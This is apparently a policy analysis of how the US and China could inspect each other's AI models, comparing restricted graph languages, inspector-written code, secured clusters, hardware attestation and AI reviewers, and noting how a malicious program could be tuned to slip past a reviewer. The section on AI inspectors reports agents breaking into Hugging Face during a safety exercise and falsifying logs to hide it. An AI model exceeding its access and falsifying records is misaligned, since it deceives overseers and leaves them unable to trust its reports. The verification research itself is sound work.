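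State A's computers would sit in an inner room, and State B would control an outer room. State B's guards would block cables and radio signals, perhaps by enclosing the computers in a large metal cage. They would search State A's operators for storage devices as they left and watch what appeared on the screens. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could bribe the guards, but point out that a model's owner already takes this risk in its own data centres.

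If State A supplied and operated the computers, it could trust them, but it would still need evidence that the weights State B brought in were those of the model in use. State B would have to load its weights onto a rival's chips, which might contain a hidden memory or transmitter. Such hardware would be less useful to State A if the chips were kept in a room that blocked signals and never left it.

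State B could even insist on destroying the chips after each inspection. By the earlier estimate, a model of about 1 TB would need 13 processors. At the $30,000 per processor that Baker and colleagues use, these would cost $390,000, which two governments could afford. By comparison, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips because of flaws in their security features would cost $120 billion.

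To stop a data centre from taking part in a large training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry enough data for the model's words but too little for training with other groups. An inspection cluster might limit communication in a similar way, with an even slower link to the outside.

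State B couldn't predict what a secret program should return, so it would have to rely on limiting the number of bits returned. If it allowed 100 bits per inspection, ten inspections could release 1,000 bits. Almost all the remaining risk would come from the guards, the operators and the equipment. A well-secured cluster might bring this risk far below the 2 per cent in the example. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent, code would detect more violations than graphs at the same risk, and the main arguments left for a restricted language would be lower cost and faster approval.

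Nobody can yet count on such a low risk. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order" and list them among the projects that states would have to start early. They also argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. A guarded room, for example, relies less on perfect chips than on each state being able to watch the other.

### Graphs by default and code by exception

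The states could use graphs for routine inspections and reserve code for disputed findings. This resembles the responses that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous evidence. An inspector would first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and then demand more intrusive measures for a narrow purpose. If doubts remained, the inspector could impose partial penalties or demand that the owner temporarily stop using a computing cluster.

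But if State A can send code only after a graph inspection has found something suspicious, detection stays at 60 per cent in the example, because State A would never get to use code on the violations that graphs can't reveal. Code would only help the states work out whether a suspicious result was a false alarm.

State A therefore needs a few code inspections that it can use without giving a reason. Suppose it makes ten graph inspections and two code inspections, and that code can reveal everything graphs can. The graph inspections detect nearly all of the 60 per cent within their reach. The two code inspections have an 86 per cent chance of detecting any of the other 30 per cent, which adds 26 percentage points. Overall detection is then 86 per cent, and the chance of a breakout is about 5 per cent.

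Three code inspections with no graph inspections would do almost as well, with 85 per cent detection and a 6 per cent chance of a breakout, so the invented numbers give only weak support for combining code and graph inspections. A better reason to combine them is that graph inspections could be frequent. State B may release several models a year, and State A has to start again with each one. If State B released three models a year and State A made three code inspections of each, the chance of at least one breakout would be 17 per cent a year. With three graph inspections of each model and two code inspections a year, it would be about 5 per cent.

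State A might use its code inspections on models an informant had warned it about, or choose some models at random so that an inspection wouldn't reveal that an informant existed. State B would want a fixed annual limit on these inspections, since State A could otherwise invent disputes to gain more access. The states should build the jointly secured cluster before they need it, because State B could otherwise cause months of delay by disputing its construction.

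State B might refuse a code inspection when one was requested. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement on AI could make such a refusal itself a violation. State B would accept such a rule more readily if it knew in advance how many inspections there could be and how much data each could release.

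Of the four designs, this combination seems most likely to satisfy both conditions, provided that State A can send code without first getting a suspicious graph result.

### Attestation and repeated runs

Graph inspections would normally take place on State B's own machines, where State A needs some assurance about what is running. One possible source is attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. It would work roughly as follows:

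1. The manufacturer builds a chip containing a secret key that the chip's owner can't read.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows it to load only approved system software.
3. State A sends a fresh random number with its request.
4. The chip hashes the interpreter, the model and the request, runs the test, and signs the hashes, the random number and the answer.
5. State A checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The random number prevents State B from sending an old answer again.

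Baker and colleagues report that developers have already published a limited version of such certificates. The UK's AI Security Institute has also run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, using Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that includes secure boot and keeps data hidden during a calculation. In this pilot, a government body tested a company's model under technical protection, but the participants were cooperating, and none was a hostile state with custody of the chips.

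If State B extracted the secret key, it could sign any answer it liked. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A Chinese owner might also suspect a back door in an American chip, while American inspectors might doubt a signature from a Chinese one.

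State A could check State B's answers without relying on attestation by repeating some of the runs on the jointly secured cluster. Baker and colleagues propose repeating random parts of training or other work to check declarations. If State B faked 10 per cent of its answers and State A repeated 20 requests chosen at random from a large number, State A would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. But if State B faked a single important answer out of 100, State A would have only a 20 per cent chance of including it in the same 20 repeats. State A should therefore repeat the most important requests as well as a random selection.

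### AI systems as reviewers and inspectors

AI systems could read State A's programs much faster than State B's engineers can. State B could use an AI reviewer without asking for State A's agreement, because a missed fault would mainly harm State B.

If State A could obtain the AI system that State B uses as its reviewer, it could privately test many versions of a malicious program and submit one that passed. If the reviewer misses 2 per cent of malicious programs, State A would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes among 100 sufficiently different versions. State B could keep its reviewer secret, but State A then couldn't check its honest programs privately before submitting them. A sound graph audit can be public, because knowing its rules doesn't help State A get forbidden data past them.

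State A might also prefer an AI reviewer because State B's engineers would never see State A's questions or methods if the AI ran on the jointly secured cluster and returned only "accept" or "refuse". State A would have to make sure that State B hadn't set the reviewer to refuse every useful test, which it could do by submitting some harmless programs that both sides had already approved along with its tests.

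Scher and Thiergart go further and suggest an AI system that both states trust to carry out the evaluation itself. It could examine everything and report only its conclusion, which might allow the states to check complicated properties without revealing the evidence. Baker and colleagues say that human inspectors pose more difficulties for confidentiality than AI agents do. Inspectors remember what they saw after they leave, whereas guards can erase a computer's memory.

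Someone would still have to build an AI inspector that neither state could secretly influence, and Scher and Thiergart say this approach depends on favourable developments in AI technology. A recent incident also suggests that the inspector would need strong barriers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. State B would have good reason to give an AI inspector no more freedom than it would give an unreviewed program, and State A would have to ask whether the inspector's report was true.

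### Reciprocity between unequal rivals

The same rules can expose one state more than the other. Suppose State A has 12 advanced models, State B has three, and each state may make 12 inspections a year. State B can then inspect each of State A's models once, while State A can inspect each of State B's four times. With the graph language in the example, State B would have a 38 per cent chance of detecting a violation in any one model, and State A would have a 59 per cent chance.

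If the agreement allows three inspections of every model instead, both states have a 57 per cent chance, but State A has to accept 36 inspections and State B only nine. The chance of at least one breakout would then be 52 per cent for State A and 17 per cent for State B with code, compared with about 4 per cent and 1 per cent with graphs. The low risk of graph inspections therefore makes it easier to treat every model equally.

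The leading state also has more to lose from each leak. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so even small hints about how the leading models work could be valuable. A test that returned only whether a model was above an agreed danger threshold would at least hide how far ahead the model was.

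Each state might also worry that the other would complete its inspection and then refuse to be inspected. They could take turns making one request at a time, so that if either stopped, it would have at most one more answer than the other. This would work well with graphs, but a single run of inspector-written code might return everything the inspector wanted.

Differences in hardware could make a jointly secured cluster harder to agree on. American inspectors would need to bring advanced chips into China, which US export rules restrict. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the best processor Chinese buyers can get under approved licences. The US could exempt chips that American staff guarded and later destroyed. Chinese inspectors might bring Chinese chips, but engineers would have to adapt an American model to run on them,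 and the model's answers might change slightly.

Some models may also run in third countries. The Institute for Progress had estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. New US rules now target such rentals. Inspecting one of these data centres would require cooperation from its operator and probably from the local government.

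### What governments have agreed to

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of this series in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House and China's State Council, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), then described its purpose in almost the same words, as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither quotation mentions access to models.

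The talks came somewhat closer to the subject in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes the same plan. Exchanging testing methods would help the two countries prepare to write joint tests, but each could do it without letting the other test its models.

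Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspecting a model could hardly settle whether a state is complying, because the promise concerns how people use a system as well as what the system can do.

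The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi were also due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. But The Straits Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of violating the two leaders' understandings with its new chip restrictions, and threatened countermeasures. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of advanced AI.

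No government appears to have publicly endorsed either a restricted intervention language or inspector-written code for checking another state's models. McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The planned channel for reporting AI incidents could still help develop some of the staff and working habits that inspections would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel would probably require dedicated technical staff, and that how long it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. If the two governments exchange testing practices, these staff could try a small graph language on an openly available model. Each side could plant a fault for the other to find, and neither would have to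 reveal anything about its own models.
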